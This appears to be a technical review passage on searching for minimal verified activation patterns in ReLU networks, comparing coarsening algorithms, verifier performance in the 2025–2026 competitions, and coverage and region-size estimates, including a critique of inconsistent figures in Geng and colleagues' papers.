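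Geng and colleagues report that StochCoarsen took only 33 calls for the digit 0. It needed so few because it stopped early, at 532 constrained neurons, 52 more than in Coarsen's pattern. The last successful call verified the pattern, but nobody has shown that it is minimal.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though. If every verified pattern had to contain the 480 neurons that Coarsen kept, the search would have to cut the surplus from 271 neurons to 52 without losing any of the 480. This would take about 2,150 calls on average, even with the best θ. Some successful samples must therefore have freed neurons that Coarsen kept, assuming the experiment sampled neurons as the paper describes. If so, the digit 0 has many different verified patterns, and the smallest may have well under 480 neurons.

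The same calculation gives a rough limit on the number of indispensable neurons, those constrained in every minimal pattern reachable from the mined pattern. Every successful sample has to keep all of them, so if there were many more than 30, the 32 samples after the first check would probably not have been enough to get down to 532.

Anyone who needs a minimal pattern can run Coarsen on the remaining 532 neurons. This brings the total to 565 calls, about a quarter fewer than running Coarsen from the start would take.

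### Adjusting θ when s is unknown

In practice, nobody knows s before the search. Liang and colleagues get around this by adjusting θ until about one sample in e verifies, which is the rate that the best θ guarantees. They write θ = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)), which keeps it between 0 and 1 for any number λ, and update λ after every call:

λ ← λ − η(V − 1/e).

Here V is 1 after a proof and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. A proof lowers λ by 0.632η, so the next sample frees more neurons. A failure raises λ by 0.368η, so the next sample frees fewer. The two effects balance when verification succeeds for 1/e of the samples.

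Geng and colleagues adopt this rule and credit it to the 2011 paper. (The loss function they derive it from has e^(−1/s) as the target rate. That is the value of θ and not the success rate. The final rule correctly uses 1/e.)

Liang and colleagues set η to 0.1, which worked well for them, though they did not check the conditions that guarantee the rule converges. At that step size, θ changes slowly. For s = 480, the best θ is about 0.998, and a search starting at 0.5 would need 168 failures in a row to reach it. The outcome of a run with only 33 calls therefore depends heavily on the starting value.

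The rule also does not determine when the search stops, because step 4 still compares the pattern's size with s. Stopping after a fixed number of calls is a simple substitute, since the search always has a verified pattern to return.

When m computers share the sampling, Liang and colleagues lower the target success rate for each sample to 1/(e·m). At least one of the m samples then succeeds about as often as a single sample did before, and each success frees more neurons.

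### Estimating the pattern from adversarial examples

OptAdvPrune starts with attacks on the network, which take much less computation than proofs. Geng and colleagues use two standard attacks. Projected gradient descent changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to raise the wrong class's score relative to the right one's, and moves the image back into an input ball whenever it leaves. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

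The method then takes three steps:

1. Attack each training image of the class.
2. Run every adversarial example through the network and find its disagreement set with the mined pattern.
3. Keep every neuron that is in at least one of these sets, and free all the others.

The information an adversarial example provides depends on the size of its disagreement set. If the set contains only one neuron, that neuron is indispensable, because the example satisfies all the other constraints and any coarser pattern that frees the neuron admits the example and fails verification. The converse also holds, provided that the mined pattern itself passes verification. Freeing an indispensable neuron alone must then admit some misclassified input, and that input contradicts the mined pattern only on that neuron.

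A disagreement set with two neurons proves only that the pattern must keep at least one of them. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the verified pattern ⟨1,1,\*,1⟩ and an adversarial example with the states ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ disagree on the second and fourth neurons. They conclude that one or both of these neurons are essential. It is also possible that neither is, because some minimal patterns keep one and some keep the other. In the four-neuron network, the tie at (2, 1) has the disagreement set {b, c}, but one minimal pattern omits b and another omits c.

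A large set from OptAdvPrune is weak evidence that all its neurons are needed. The input (0, −0.1) fits ⟨1,0,1,0⟩, and the network assigns it to class 1. An attack that can change each coordinate by up to 0.2 can move it to (0, 0.1), where the weighted sums of a, b, c and d are −0.1, 0.1, −0.02 and 0.01. The states are then ⟨0,1,0,1⟩, and the network predicts class 2. This input contradicts all four constraints, so OptAdvPrune keeps all four neurons, although constraining c alone is sufficient.

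A stronger attack would not find the two-member disagreement sets, because the inputs that produce them are all ties, and an attack that looks for a change of class does not return ties. The smallest set such an attack can find is {b, c, d}, from inputs such as (0.4, 0.3).

OptAdvPrune keeps the union of all the sets, so more adversarial examples can enlarge its pattern but never shrink it. The exact loop in the previous section instead searches for a smallest group of neurons that contains at least one neuron from each set. Its candidates are much smaller, but most of them fail verification at first, so the loop needs many more verifier calls.

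Two precautions keep the union from growing unnecessarily. An implementation should discard attacks that did not change the prediction, which the printed pseudocode does not do. It also makes sense to attack only images that fit the mined pattern. About a fifth of the training images of the digit 0 contradict some constraints of the pattern mined at δ = 0.99 even before the attack. Those contradictions may carry over to the adversarial example and add neurons to the union that are unrelated to the misclassification.

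### What a final verifier call adds

The pattern from OptAdvPrune is a guess until a verifier has checked it. It excludes every adversarial example that the attacks found, because it keeps at least one neuron from each disagreement set, but it may admit others. In the earlier network of towns and roads, at least one of the neurons at each road's two ends must stay on. If the attacks found adversarial examples for only one road, OptAdvPrune would keep the neurons at that road's two ends and leave every road between other towns unprotected.

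If the verifier finds a proof, the guessed pattern is verified. A counterexample gives a new disagreement set, which shares no neuron with those kept so far. Adding this set makes the pattern finer, and the verifier can run again. If the mined pattern verifies, the process must end in a proof, at the latest once it has restored all the original constraints. Geng and colleagues describe a similar loop, which samples more adversarial examples until the proof succeeds.

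They call the result an upper bound, but this is correct only once the pattern has been verified. A smallest pattern then can't have more constrained neurons than this one.

Even after the proof, it does not limit the size of every minimal pattern. In the network with one central town and 100 others, OptAdvPrune could find a single road and keep the neurons at its two ends. Those two neurons would pass verification because one of them belongs to the central town. But the 100 neurons of the other towns also form a minimal pattern.

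The result may also miss some neurons that minimal patterns use. Geng and colleagues' formula for essential neurons includes every neuron constrained in at least one minimal pattern. The disagreement sets of all wrongly classified inputs would together include every such neuron, but the attacks find only some of these inputs and so can miss neurons. For the digit 0, OptAdvPrune kept 618 neurons, which included only 445 of the 480 in Coarsen's pattern.

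### Two methods from the preprint

In their 2024 preprint, Geng and colleagues also tested two methods that are not among the published paper's three approaches. Sample_Refine, adapted from another algorithm by Liang and colleagues, starts with an empty pattern and adds one neuron per round. In each round, it samples several patterns, runs the verifier on each, and adds the neuron that appears most often in those that verify. The search ends when the collected neurons form a verified pattern or when their number reaches s. In the second case, the pattern may fail verification.

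This voting needs a lot of samples. If d neurons appear in at least one minimal pattern, the number of samples per round has to grow with d², and d is at least 480 for the digit 0. The experiment made 4,059 calls to collect 564 neurons. That is about seven calls per neuron if the search started from nothing, far too few for the counts to separate useful neurons from others. (The printed pseudocode also leaves the neurons already collected out of each new sample. Liang and colleagues keep them in, and an implementation should do the same.)

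The other method, Gradient_Search, makes no verifier calls. It uses the margin, the amount by which the correct class leads, and how steeply the margin changes with one neuron's output. If the pattern requires a neuron to be off, Gradient_Search keeps the neuron in the pattern when some input switches it on and the margin there is small but changes steeply. A slight change in the neuron's output would then probably make the network misclassify. For a neuron that should be on, Gradient_Search looks for misclassified inputs on which the neuron is off.

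For the digit 0, Gradient_Search kept 195 neurons, including 160 of Coarsen's 480. The preprint reports no proof for the resulting pattern. Geng and colleagues suggest using the neurons that both Gradient_Search and OptAdvPrune select as a starting point for Sample_Refine.

### Pattern sizes and verifier calls

The experiments used two networks. The smaller one has four layers of 32 neurons and classifies tumours from the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset as class 0 or class 1. The larger one is the four-layer MNIST network from the earlier experiments. Geng and colleagues mined the patterns at δ = 0.95 for the breast cancer network and δ = 0.99 for the MNIST network.

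The table gives the number of constrained neurons, with the number of verifier calls in brackets. The figures for Sample_Refine and Gradient_Search come from the preprint, and the others are in the published paper.

| Method | Cancer, label 0 | Cancer, label 1 | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern | 102 (1) | 93 (1) | 751 (1) | 745 (1) | 712 (1) |
| Coarsen | 31 (102) | 32 (93) | 480 (751) | 491 (745) | 506 (712) |
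| StochCoarsen | 42 (47) | 45 (41) | 532 (33) | 559 (27) | 562 (25) |
| OptAdvPrune | 61 (1) | 54 (3) | 618 (15) | 630 (18) | 699 (21) |
| Sample_Refine | 53 (187) | 56 (264) | 564 (4,059) | 570 (3,663) | 581 (4,532) |
| Gradient_Search | 43 (none) | 39 (none) | 195 (none) | 237 (none) | 169 (none) |

StochCoarsen compares well with Coarsen. On the three digits, it freed 73% to 81% as many neurons with less than 5% of the calls. On the cancer network, it freed 79% and 85% as many but needed almost half the calls. However, the sampling is random, and the tables give one figure per class and don't show how much the results vary between runs.

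OptAdvPrune did best on the cancer network. For label 0, it freed 41 neurons with one call, while Coarsen freed 71 with 102 calls. On MNIST, it made 15 to 21 calls, compared with 25 to 33 for StochCoarsen, but freed far fewer neurons. For the digit 4, it removed 13 of the 712 constraints with 21 calls, while StochCoarsen removed 150 with 25.

The figures do not support the published paper's claim that OptAdvPrune gives a tight upper bound on the smallest pattern when its first guess verifies. For label 0, the first guess of 61 neurons verified, but Coarsen found a verified pattern about half that size.

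Sample_Refine did worse than Coarsen in all five cases, making more calls and ending with a larger pattern. Gradient_Search gave the fewest neurons on MNIST, but it does not prove its results, so its figures are not comparable with those of the methods that use a verifier.

The number of calls is also only a rough guide to running time, since calls can take much longer as the pattern gets coarser.

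### Figures that do not fit together

Only the MNIST results for the digits 0, 1 and 4 seem usable. The published appendix also lists pattern sizes and calls for the other seven digits, but the figures for 2 and 7 repeat those for 0 in every row, those for 3 and 8 repeat those for 1, and those for 5 and 9 repeat those for 4. Three different digits are very unlikely to give the same four pattern sizes.

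Only the digit 6 has some figures of its own, and these also look doubtful. The mined patterns for 6 and 4 both have size 712, but the number of calls reported for Coarsen on 6 is 708. In every other case, that number equals the size of the mined pattern.

The 2024 preprint gives another reason for doubt. Geng and colleagues explain that they chose the digits 0, 1 and 4 because verification of the mined patterns for the other digits either timed out or failed. Coarsen and StochCoarsen both stop at the first step in that case, so they could not have produced the results in the appendix from those patterns.

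The OptAdvPrune figures have a different problem. The preprint and the published paper report the same pattern sizes, including 618 for the digit 0, but the preprint's method made no verifier calls, while the published paper reports 15. If the first 14 calls failed and the last succeeded, the method must have added neurons to the pattern, so the published pattern should be larger than the preprint's.

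The published text also says that OptAdvPrune found "445 and 160 of the 480 neurons" in Coarsen's pattern, but a single method should have only one count. In the preprint, 445 is the count for OptAdvPrune, then called Adversarial_Prune, and 160 is the count for Gradient_Search. The published paper makes a similar mistake for the cancer network, where it says OptAdvPrune found 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern for label 0. The preprint attributes those 25 to the two methods together.

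OptAdvPrune only frees neurons, so by monotonicity its pattern must fit at least as many images as the mined one. In the preprint, the mined pattern for the digit 1 covers 85.11% of the test images but OptAdvPrune's pattern covers only 76.51%, so the two figures can't both be right. The main table of the published paper has corrected figures that satisfy this requirement, but the appendix still lists the old ones under the digits 3 and 8.

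The time limits also differ, at ten minutes per call in the preprint and five in the published paper, yet both report the same sizes and numbers of calls for Coarsen and StochCoarsen. Both versions keep a neuron constrained when a call times out, so a shorter limit could easily have changed the results.

Because of these problems, the MNIST comparison is based on three digits, and the figures for OptAdvPrune are less certain than the others. The methods are unaffected, since their logic can be checked without the experiments.

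### Which method to use

Coarsen is the best choice if the pattern has to be minimal and there is time for one call per constrained neuron. That is realistic for a network like the breast cancer one, where about a hundred calls are enough. If the pattern is expected to contain only a few dozen neurons out of many hundreds, QuickXplain or ActiveCoarsen should find a minimal one with fewer calls.

StochCoarsen is suitable when only a few dozen calls are possible and a reasonably coarse pattern is enough. It is also a good first stage for Coarsen, which then needs one fewer call for each constraint StochCoarsen has removed.

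For a small network, trying OptAdvPrune first takes little computation. If its pattern verifies, so does the mined one, and the search can continue from the coarser pattern. For label 0 on the cancer network, verifying OptAdvPrune's pattern would take one call and running Coarsen on it 61 more, giving a minimal pattern after 62 calls, compared with 103 from the mined pattern. The result might differ from the table's, since the starting pattern affects which minimal pattern Coarsen can reach.

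OptAdvPrune and Gradient_Search still run on networks too large for any verifier, such as the image classifier VGG-19, but their results there are unproved estimates. These estimates can help researchers choose which neurons to study, but they can't certify a prediction.

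## What limits the verifier

StochCoarsen and OptAdvPrune reduce the number of verifier calls, but the total search time also depends on how long each call takes. Calls tend to get slower as a search frees more neurons, because each freed neuron is one more ReLU that the verifier may have to check in both states. On the MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the mined pattern for the digit 0 leaves 273 neurons free, and Coarsen's final pattern leaves 544 free.

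### Splitting on free neurons

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound, which Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) explain step by step in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. The verifier first replaces the ReLUs with simple approximations and computes a lower bound on the right class's margin. A positive bound proves the statement. If the bound is negative, the statement may still be true, because the approximations allow combinations of neuron values that no input produces. The verifier then picks a ReLU that could still be either on or off and splits the problem into one case for each state. Each case needs one fewer approximation, so its bound is usually tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample.

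The four-neuron network shows how this works. Suppose the verifier has to check ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩ for class 1 on the square from −2 to 2, using only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 4. Since c is on, it lies between 0 and 2, and d is at most 0.1 · 4 = 0.4. The margin is

y₁ − y₂ = 2(c − d) ≥ 2(0 − 0.4) = −0.8.

This is a false alarm, because the bound combines c = 0 with d = 0.4 and no input produces both. Splitting on d resolves it. If d is off, the margin is 2c, which is positive. If d is on, the case contains no inputs, because c and d are never on together.

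The finer pattern ⟨\*,\*,1,0⟩ needs no split because d is off from the start, yet the two patterns have the same region. A constraint can therefore reduce the verifier's work even if it excludes no inputs, and removing it during the search makes the next verifier call harder without increasing coverage.

Splitting on k open neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because one good bound can settle a case with hundreds of open neurons. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases for five image classifiers tested on input balls.

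The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of open neurons. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more neurons that can change state within the input region. This makes the same statement harder to prove. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, the two best tools proved 96 of the benchmark's statements, while SuperSimple, a baseline that computes bounds but never splits, proved 28.

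### Loose bounds without an input ball

The bounds also depend on the size of the input region. In a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, −1), the same calculation gives a margin of at least 1.72 without any pattern or split. The sum for a stays between 1.8 and 2.2, c must be on, d must be off, and only b can change state. On the square from −10 to 10, the bound for ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩ falls to −4, although the statement is still true there.

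For an MNIST image, a ball of radius 0.05 lets each pixel vary over a range of at most 0.1, while a pattern without a ball allows the full range from 0 to 1. Without the ball, the possible range of every first-layer sum is at least ten times as wide, and the looser bounds carry over to each later layer.

The pattern can narrow the range of inputs, but only if the verifier uses it. In the four-neuron network, ⟨1,0,\*,\*⟩ requires x₂ < x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁. Adding the two inequalities shows that x₂ is negative, which removes half of the square. A tool that bounds each neuron from the original square alone misses this reduction.

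Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to the verifier α,β-CROWN, discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. The verifier's developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). On one set of problems about the stability of controllers, it cut the running time by more than half. It seems well suited to patterns without a ball, but the developers do not mention testing it on them.

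### The time budget

In the 2025 experiments, Geng and colleagues gave Marabou five minutes per query. If that limit covers a whole call, the 751 calls for the digit 0 can take up to almost 63 hours, and StochCoarsen's 33 calls can take up to 2.75 hours. If the limit applies separately to each of the nine wrong digits, the 751 calls can take up to about 23 days.

Coarsen freed 271 neurons for this digit, so 271 of its tests ended in a proof. The other 480 ended in a counterexample or a timeout, and the paper does not give the number of each. Each timeout uses the full five minutes, so if all 480 tests timed out, they alone took 40 hours.

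Coarsen tests one neuron after another, but several computers can share the work by each testing a different neuron of the same current pattern. Every counterexample stays valid for the rest of the search. Proofs are harder to combine, because even if two computers each prove that one neuron can be freed, freeing both may still fail. The search therefore accepts one result and tests the other neuron again.

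### What a timeout does to minimality

Geng and colleagues keep a neuron constrained when the verifier call testing it times out, so the final pattern is verified but may not be minimal. A longer time limit or a different verifier might show that some of the constrained neurons can be freed.

If a program records why it kept each neuron, it can bound the size of a minimal pattern. Suppose the final pattern has s constrained neurons, and t of them stayed because of timeouts. Each of the other s − t stayed because removing its constraint produced a counterexample, so every verified pattern coarser than the final one must constrain them too. A minimal pattern reached by removing more constraints from the final one therefore has between s − t and s constrained neurons. Only the t uncertain neurons need another test with a longer time limit.

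Timeouts also weaken the argument that a single pass is enough, which depends on a failure on one pattern implying a failure on every coarser pattern. This holds when the verifier finds a counterexample, but it may time out on a finer pattern and still prove a coarser one, because its running time depends on which neurons it splits and how tight its bounds are. A second pass can therefore free neurons whose checks timed out in the first, even with the same time limit.

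Ren and colleagues measured a related effect inside α,β-CROWN. They compared the bound for each case before and after fixing the state of one more neuron. Fixing a neuron can only shrink the set of inputs, so the bound should not get worse, but it did in 0.1% to 3.4% of these steps, depending on the network. This can happen because the tool adjusts the slopes of its approximations separately for each case, and the slopes it finds for the smaller case can be worse. Most of the drops disappeared after one further split. They measured only single bounds on input balls, so the results do not show how often a whole call would time out on a finer pattern but not on a coarser one.

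Coarsen stops if the mined pattern fails the first verifier call, which is correct after a counterexample but premature after a timeout. A faster verifier or a longer time limit might still provide a starting point for some of the seven digits that the 2024 preprint left out.

### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition gives the best picture of what verifiers can currently do. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track in 2026. Second place that year went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers observe that the best tools now combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed quickly on graphics processors. Marabou, the verifier used for the pattern results on MNIST, is not ranked in either year.

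The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 layers of 50 neurons, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve | small controllers, 2 to 6 inputs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA | 7 layers of 250 neurons, 784 or 3,072 inputs | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
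| TinyImageNet | convolutional, 3.6 million parameters | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, about 70,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

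The CORA networks are the closest to the MNIST network used in the pattern experiments. Within the short time limit of about 30 seconds per problem, no tool solved more than 152 of the 180 problems. Most of those answers were counterexamples, whereas a search for a coarse pattern needs proofs.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be hard. In a benchmark of such networks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness statements with radii of at most 8/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per statement, the verifier left 2,994 undecided. For one wide network, it left 14% of the statements undecided.

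Nearly all the image problems cover only small changes to one image, so they are easier than verifying a pattern over all possible images on the same network. The competition also includes problems that cover an entire input space, but these have far fewer inputs. The cersyve benchmark covers every state of a control system described by two to six numbers. The 3-SAT benchmark lets up to 100 inputs range from 0 to 1, and its networks have up to 700 hidden neurons. Four tools solved all 100 of its problems in 2026. Verifiers can therefore sometimes handle hundreds of open neurons, although these networks have a special structure that an image classifier with 784 inputs lacks.

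Verifiers are also sometimes wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT in 2026 and one for α,β-CROWN. In a search for a minimal pattern, one wrong proof removes a neuron that should stay in the pattern, and every later step starts from the wrong pattern. Checking the final pattern with a second verifier takes only one more call.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

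The same definition of activation patterns works for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions, and each position has its own ReLU, which a pattern can set to on or off. Verification is difficult because of the number of neurons. The published proofs for convolutional patterns come from the 2023 CIFAR-10 experiments, which used 2,568 ReLUs and also restricted inputs to a ball. Geng and colleagues did not attempt proofs for VGG-19, even though they considered only its fully connected layers.

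Transformers are harder to verify with activation patterns. Their attention layers multiply values that depend on the input and use softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions, so fixing the ReLU states does not make the network linear. Many transformers also replace the ReLU with a smooth function that has no natural on and off state, so a pattern could constrain only any remaining ReLUs.

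The transformers in the competition are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 models, with two and three layers and three attention heads each, which the α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept shallow and narrow. The perturbation radius is 1/255. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. However, the α,β-CROWN team had removed most problems with adversarial examples when it built the benchmark, and it warns that the remaining ones may not expose incorrect proofs.

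### Which tools accept constraints on hidden neurons

Marabou accepts activation pattern constraints directly. The other leading tools already use such constraints internally, because every split fixes the state of a neuron. Ren and colleagues describe a branch-and-bound procedure whose bound computation takes a list of fixed ReLU states. This list is an activation pattern. It is empty at the start, so to verify a given pattern, the procedure could start with that pattern's constraints instead.

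α,β-CROWN has an efficient way to include these constraints in its bounds. Suppose a neuron must be off, so its weighted sum z(x) is at most zero, and f(x) is the margin. For any number β ≥ 0,

min f(x) over inputs with z(x) ≤ 0 is at least min [f(x) + βz(x)] over all inputs.

The inequality holds because βz(x) is never positive on inputs that meet the constraint. The right-hand side has no side condition, so the tool can bound it quickly, and it adjusts β to make the bound as high as possible. NeuralSAT also works with partial lists of neuron states, which it extends one decision at a time, like a solver for logical formulas. Starting either tool from a pattern looks like a modest code change, but the competition reports describe no such use.

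These tools usually take problems written in VNN-LIB, the competition's standard specification format. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. According to Ladner and colleagues, it adds a formal grammar, nonlinear operations and statements about several networks at once. They do not say in their summary whether a specification can refer to hidden neurons.

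A workaround for this that should work with either version is to add the weighted sums of the constrained neurons to the network's outputs. The specification then describes a counterexample as an output where the "on" sums are positive, the "off" sums are at most zero, and a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. The LinearizeNN benchmark similarly passes the inputs through to the output so that a specification can compare the two. However, a tool may treat the added conditions as ordinary output constraints and never use them to fix the ReLUs, which would lose much of the pattern's benefit.

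### Checking only the new half of the region

Successive calls to the verifier in Coarsen are nearly identical, so repeating all the work is wasteful. When the search frees neuron i in a verified pattern Q, the new region consists of the old region and the region of Q with neuron i reversed. The verifier has already proved the old region, so it only needs to check the reversed one.

In the four-neuron network, ⟨\*,\*,1,0⟩ is already verified for class 1, so freeing neuron d only requires checking ⟨\*,\*,1,1⟩, whose region is empty. In general, flipping one neuron's state in a verified pattern Q gives a pattern that constrains as many neurons as Q. Checking that pattern leaves one fewer ReLU open than checking the whole coarser pattern. The published version of Coarsen checks the whole coarser pattern every time.

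The saving is limited because the number of open neurons still grows during the search. It is also less useful for StochCoarsen, where one sample frees many neurons and the old region is only a small part of the new one.

### Reading the needed constraints from a proof

A proof may leave some of its constraints unused. For ⟨1,0,1,0⟩, one proof uses only the facts that d is off and c is on, which make the margin 2c and therefore positive. A search could then free both a and b without another verifier call. A different proof uses only the states of a and b, which give c = 0.5a and d = 0, so the margin is a. Which neurons the search can free depends on which proof the tool finds, just as Coarsen's result depends on the order of testing.

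When the verifier splits a problem, each case has its own proof, and the search has to keep every constraint that at least one case uses. In α,β-CROWN, the values of β give a first indication, since β = 0 means that a constraint did not contribute through the formula above. The proof may still depend on that constraint, because fixing a neuron's state also replaces its ReLU with an exact linear function. To rule this out, the program would have to restore the approximation for the neuron and check that the bound is still positive. This takes one bound computation per case, which is much less computation than a new search.

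Tools do not yet routinely produce proofs that a separate program can check. Both competition reports mention growing research on such proofs, but they describe requiring them from every tool as a longer-term goal. Neither report mentions using them to shrink activation patterns.

### Learning conflicts between neuron states

A verifier can also remember combinations of states that cannot lead to a counterexample. Once it has settled the case where c and d are both on, it can skip that combination everywhere else. If sᵢ is 1 when neuron i is on and 0 when it is off, the conflict is the inequality s_c + s_d ≤ 1. For a conflict with a set A of "on" neurons and a set B of "off" neurons, the inequality is

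∑ sᵢ (i in A) + ∑ (1 − sⱼ) (j in B) ≤ |A| + |B| − 1.

NeuralSAT takes this idea, conflict-driven clause learning, from solvers for logical formulas, which have long used it. α,β-CROWN has a related technique, BICCOS, which turns settled cases into inequalities like the one above and uses them to tighten the bounds on other cases. Shorter conflicts are more useful because they rule out more combinations.

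*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much this can save. The method alternates between proposing on and off states for the neurons and checking whether any input fits them. When a proposal fails, the method extracts a small conflict that rules out a whole family of proposals. In tests on MNIST, this reduced the number of proposals by up to 87.6% and made the search up to 13.4 times faster than standard versions of the method. The networks were small, such as one with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Li and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of conflicts, but the limit grows with the number of inputs, so it is much tighter for a controller with five inputs than for an image with 784.

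Reusing conflicts could be especially valuable in a search for a minimal pattern, because the network and the class stay the same between calls. A conflict remains valid as long as it lists every pattern constraint used to derive it. For example, if the derivation relied on neuron a being on and the search later frees a, the conflict must include that state.

Researchers at POSTECH, a university in South Korea, are working on saving conflicts from one run for use in later ones. Their project page, *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, gives an example in which one active neuron and one inactive neuron together mean that a third cannot be active. They plan to keep such rules in a database and load them when verifying a similar network. As of October 2025, they were still developing an efficient way to shorten the rules, and the page gives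 no measurements.

### Visiting fewer cases

Zhang and colleagues change the order in which branch and bound visits its cases. Their method starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by the bound and the number of splits so far. On 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster for MNIST and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10, mainly on problems that have a counterexample. Such a method could suit Coarsen, where more than half of the tests for the digit 0 ended without a proof.

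Ren and colleagues instead fix several neurons at once and jump ahead to the point where the bound should become positive. If they jump too far, they go back and look for the earliest point where the proof works. This reduced the average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

Both groups tested their methods on input balls, as did Li and colleagues. The speed-ups may not hold for patterns without a ball, where the initial bounds are much looser and the verifier begins with hundreds of neurons already fixed. A direct test would be to run the same Coarsen search with Marabou and with a modified α,β-CROWN, and compare the running times and the number of neurons that stay constrained only because of timeouts.

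## Judging a verified pattern by its coverage, region size and guarantee

If the verifier answers enough queries, a search ends with a proof about every input in a pattern region. The value of that proof depends partly on how many real inputs the region contains, which coverage measures on labelled data, and on how far the region extends around them. It also depends on what the proof guarantees about a new input that fits the pattern. The proof establishes which class the network predicts, but not whether that class is correct.

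### Coverage before and after coarsening

The table shows the share of each class's test data that fits the patterns from the 2025 experiments by Geng and colleagues.

| Class | Mined pattern | OptAdvPrune | StochCoarsen | Coarsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 81.40% | 89.37% | 92.34% | 95.35% |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 80.28% | 87.28% | 91.52% | 94.37% |
| Digit 0 | 71.51% | 81.32% | 93.01% | 98.78% |
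| Digit 1 | 70.11% | 85.51% | 93.68% | 98.59% |
| Digit 4 | 75.24% | 84.12% | 93.64% | 97.45% |

Coarsen frees the most neurons and has the highest coverage for all five classes. StochCoarsen's coverage is within six percentage points of Coarsen's, and it uses far fewer verifier calls. OptAdvPrune's coverage is 7 to 15 percentage points higher than the mined pattern's.

The gains on MNIST are probably smaller than the table suggests. The table puts the mined pattern's coverage for the digit 0 at 71.51%, but the 2023 counts put it at 79.1%. The 2023 figure seems more reliable, because no whole number of the 980 test images equals 71.51% (700 would be 71.43%, and 701 would be 71.53%). Starting from 79.1%, Coarsen adds about 20 points of coverage instead of 27.

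Coarsen's own MNIST figures do match whole numbers of images, which allows a comparison with the patterns mined at δ = 1.00:

| Digit | Test images | Fit the pattern mined at δ = 1.00 | Fit Coarsen's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 967 | 968 |
| 1 | 1,135 | 1,124 | 1,119 |
| 4 | 982 | 959 | 957 |

Coarsen's patterns cover almost the same number of images as the ten patterns mined at δ = 1.00. All of Coarsen's patterns have a proof, while at most one of those ten can pass verification. Mining at a strict threshold and then coarsening therefore recovers nearly all the coverage lost by using that threshold.

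Coarsen's three MNIST patterns cover between 98.5% and 98.9% of the training images and about the same share of the test images, so the search does not seem to have overfitted the patterns to the training data.

The breast cancer results use much less data. The percentages match a test set with 43 cases of label 0 and 71 of label 1. Coverage rises from 35 to 41 cases for label 0 and from 57 to 67 for label 1.

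Coarsen's two patterns cover 108 test cases, one short of the most that any pair of verified patterns could cover. The network assigns every input in a verified pattern's region to the pattern's class, so the pattern can't cover a case of that class that the network misclassifies. The preprint by Geng and colleagues gives the network's test accuracy as 95.61%, or 109 of 114 cases, which limits a pair's coverage to 109.

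### Estimating the size of a region

Coverage counts only inputs that someone has already collected. To measure how much of the whole input space a pattern covers, one would need the volume of its region. Computing the exact volume is NP-hard even for a convex region with flat sides, and many pattern regions are not convex. Geng and colleagues therefore estimate it with a box:

1. Collect the training inputs that fit the pattern. As the centre of the box, choose the one whose largest L∞ distance to any of the others is smallest.
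2. Starting from the centre, increase the first coordinate alone until the input no longer fits the pattern, and use binary search to locate that point. Do the same in the other direction. The two distances are U₁ and L₁.
3. Repeat this for all n coordinates and multiply the widths:

V = (U₁ + L₁) · (U₂ + L₂) · … · (Uₙ + Lₙ).

Dividing V for the coarser pattern by V for the mined one gives an estimate of how much the region has grown.

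The choice of centre can change this estimate considerably, as the four-neuron network shows. On the square from −2 to 2, relaxing ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ to ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩ increases the region's area from 4 to 6.86, a factor of 1.71. The table gives the estimates for two centres.

| Centre | Box for ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ | Box for ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩ | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 2.43 = 7.29 | 3.64 |
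| (0, −1) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.50 |

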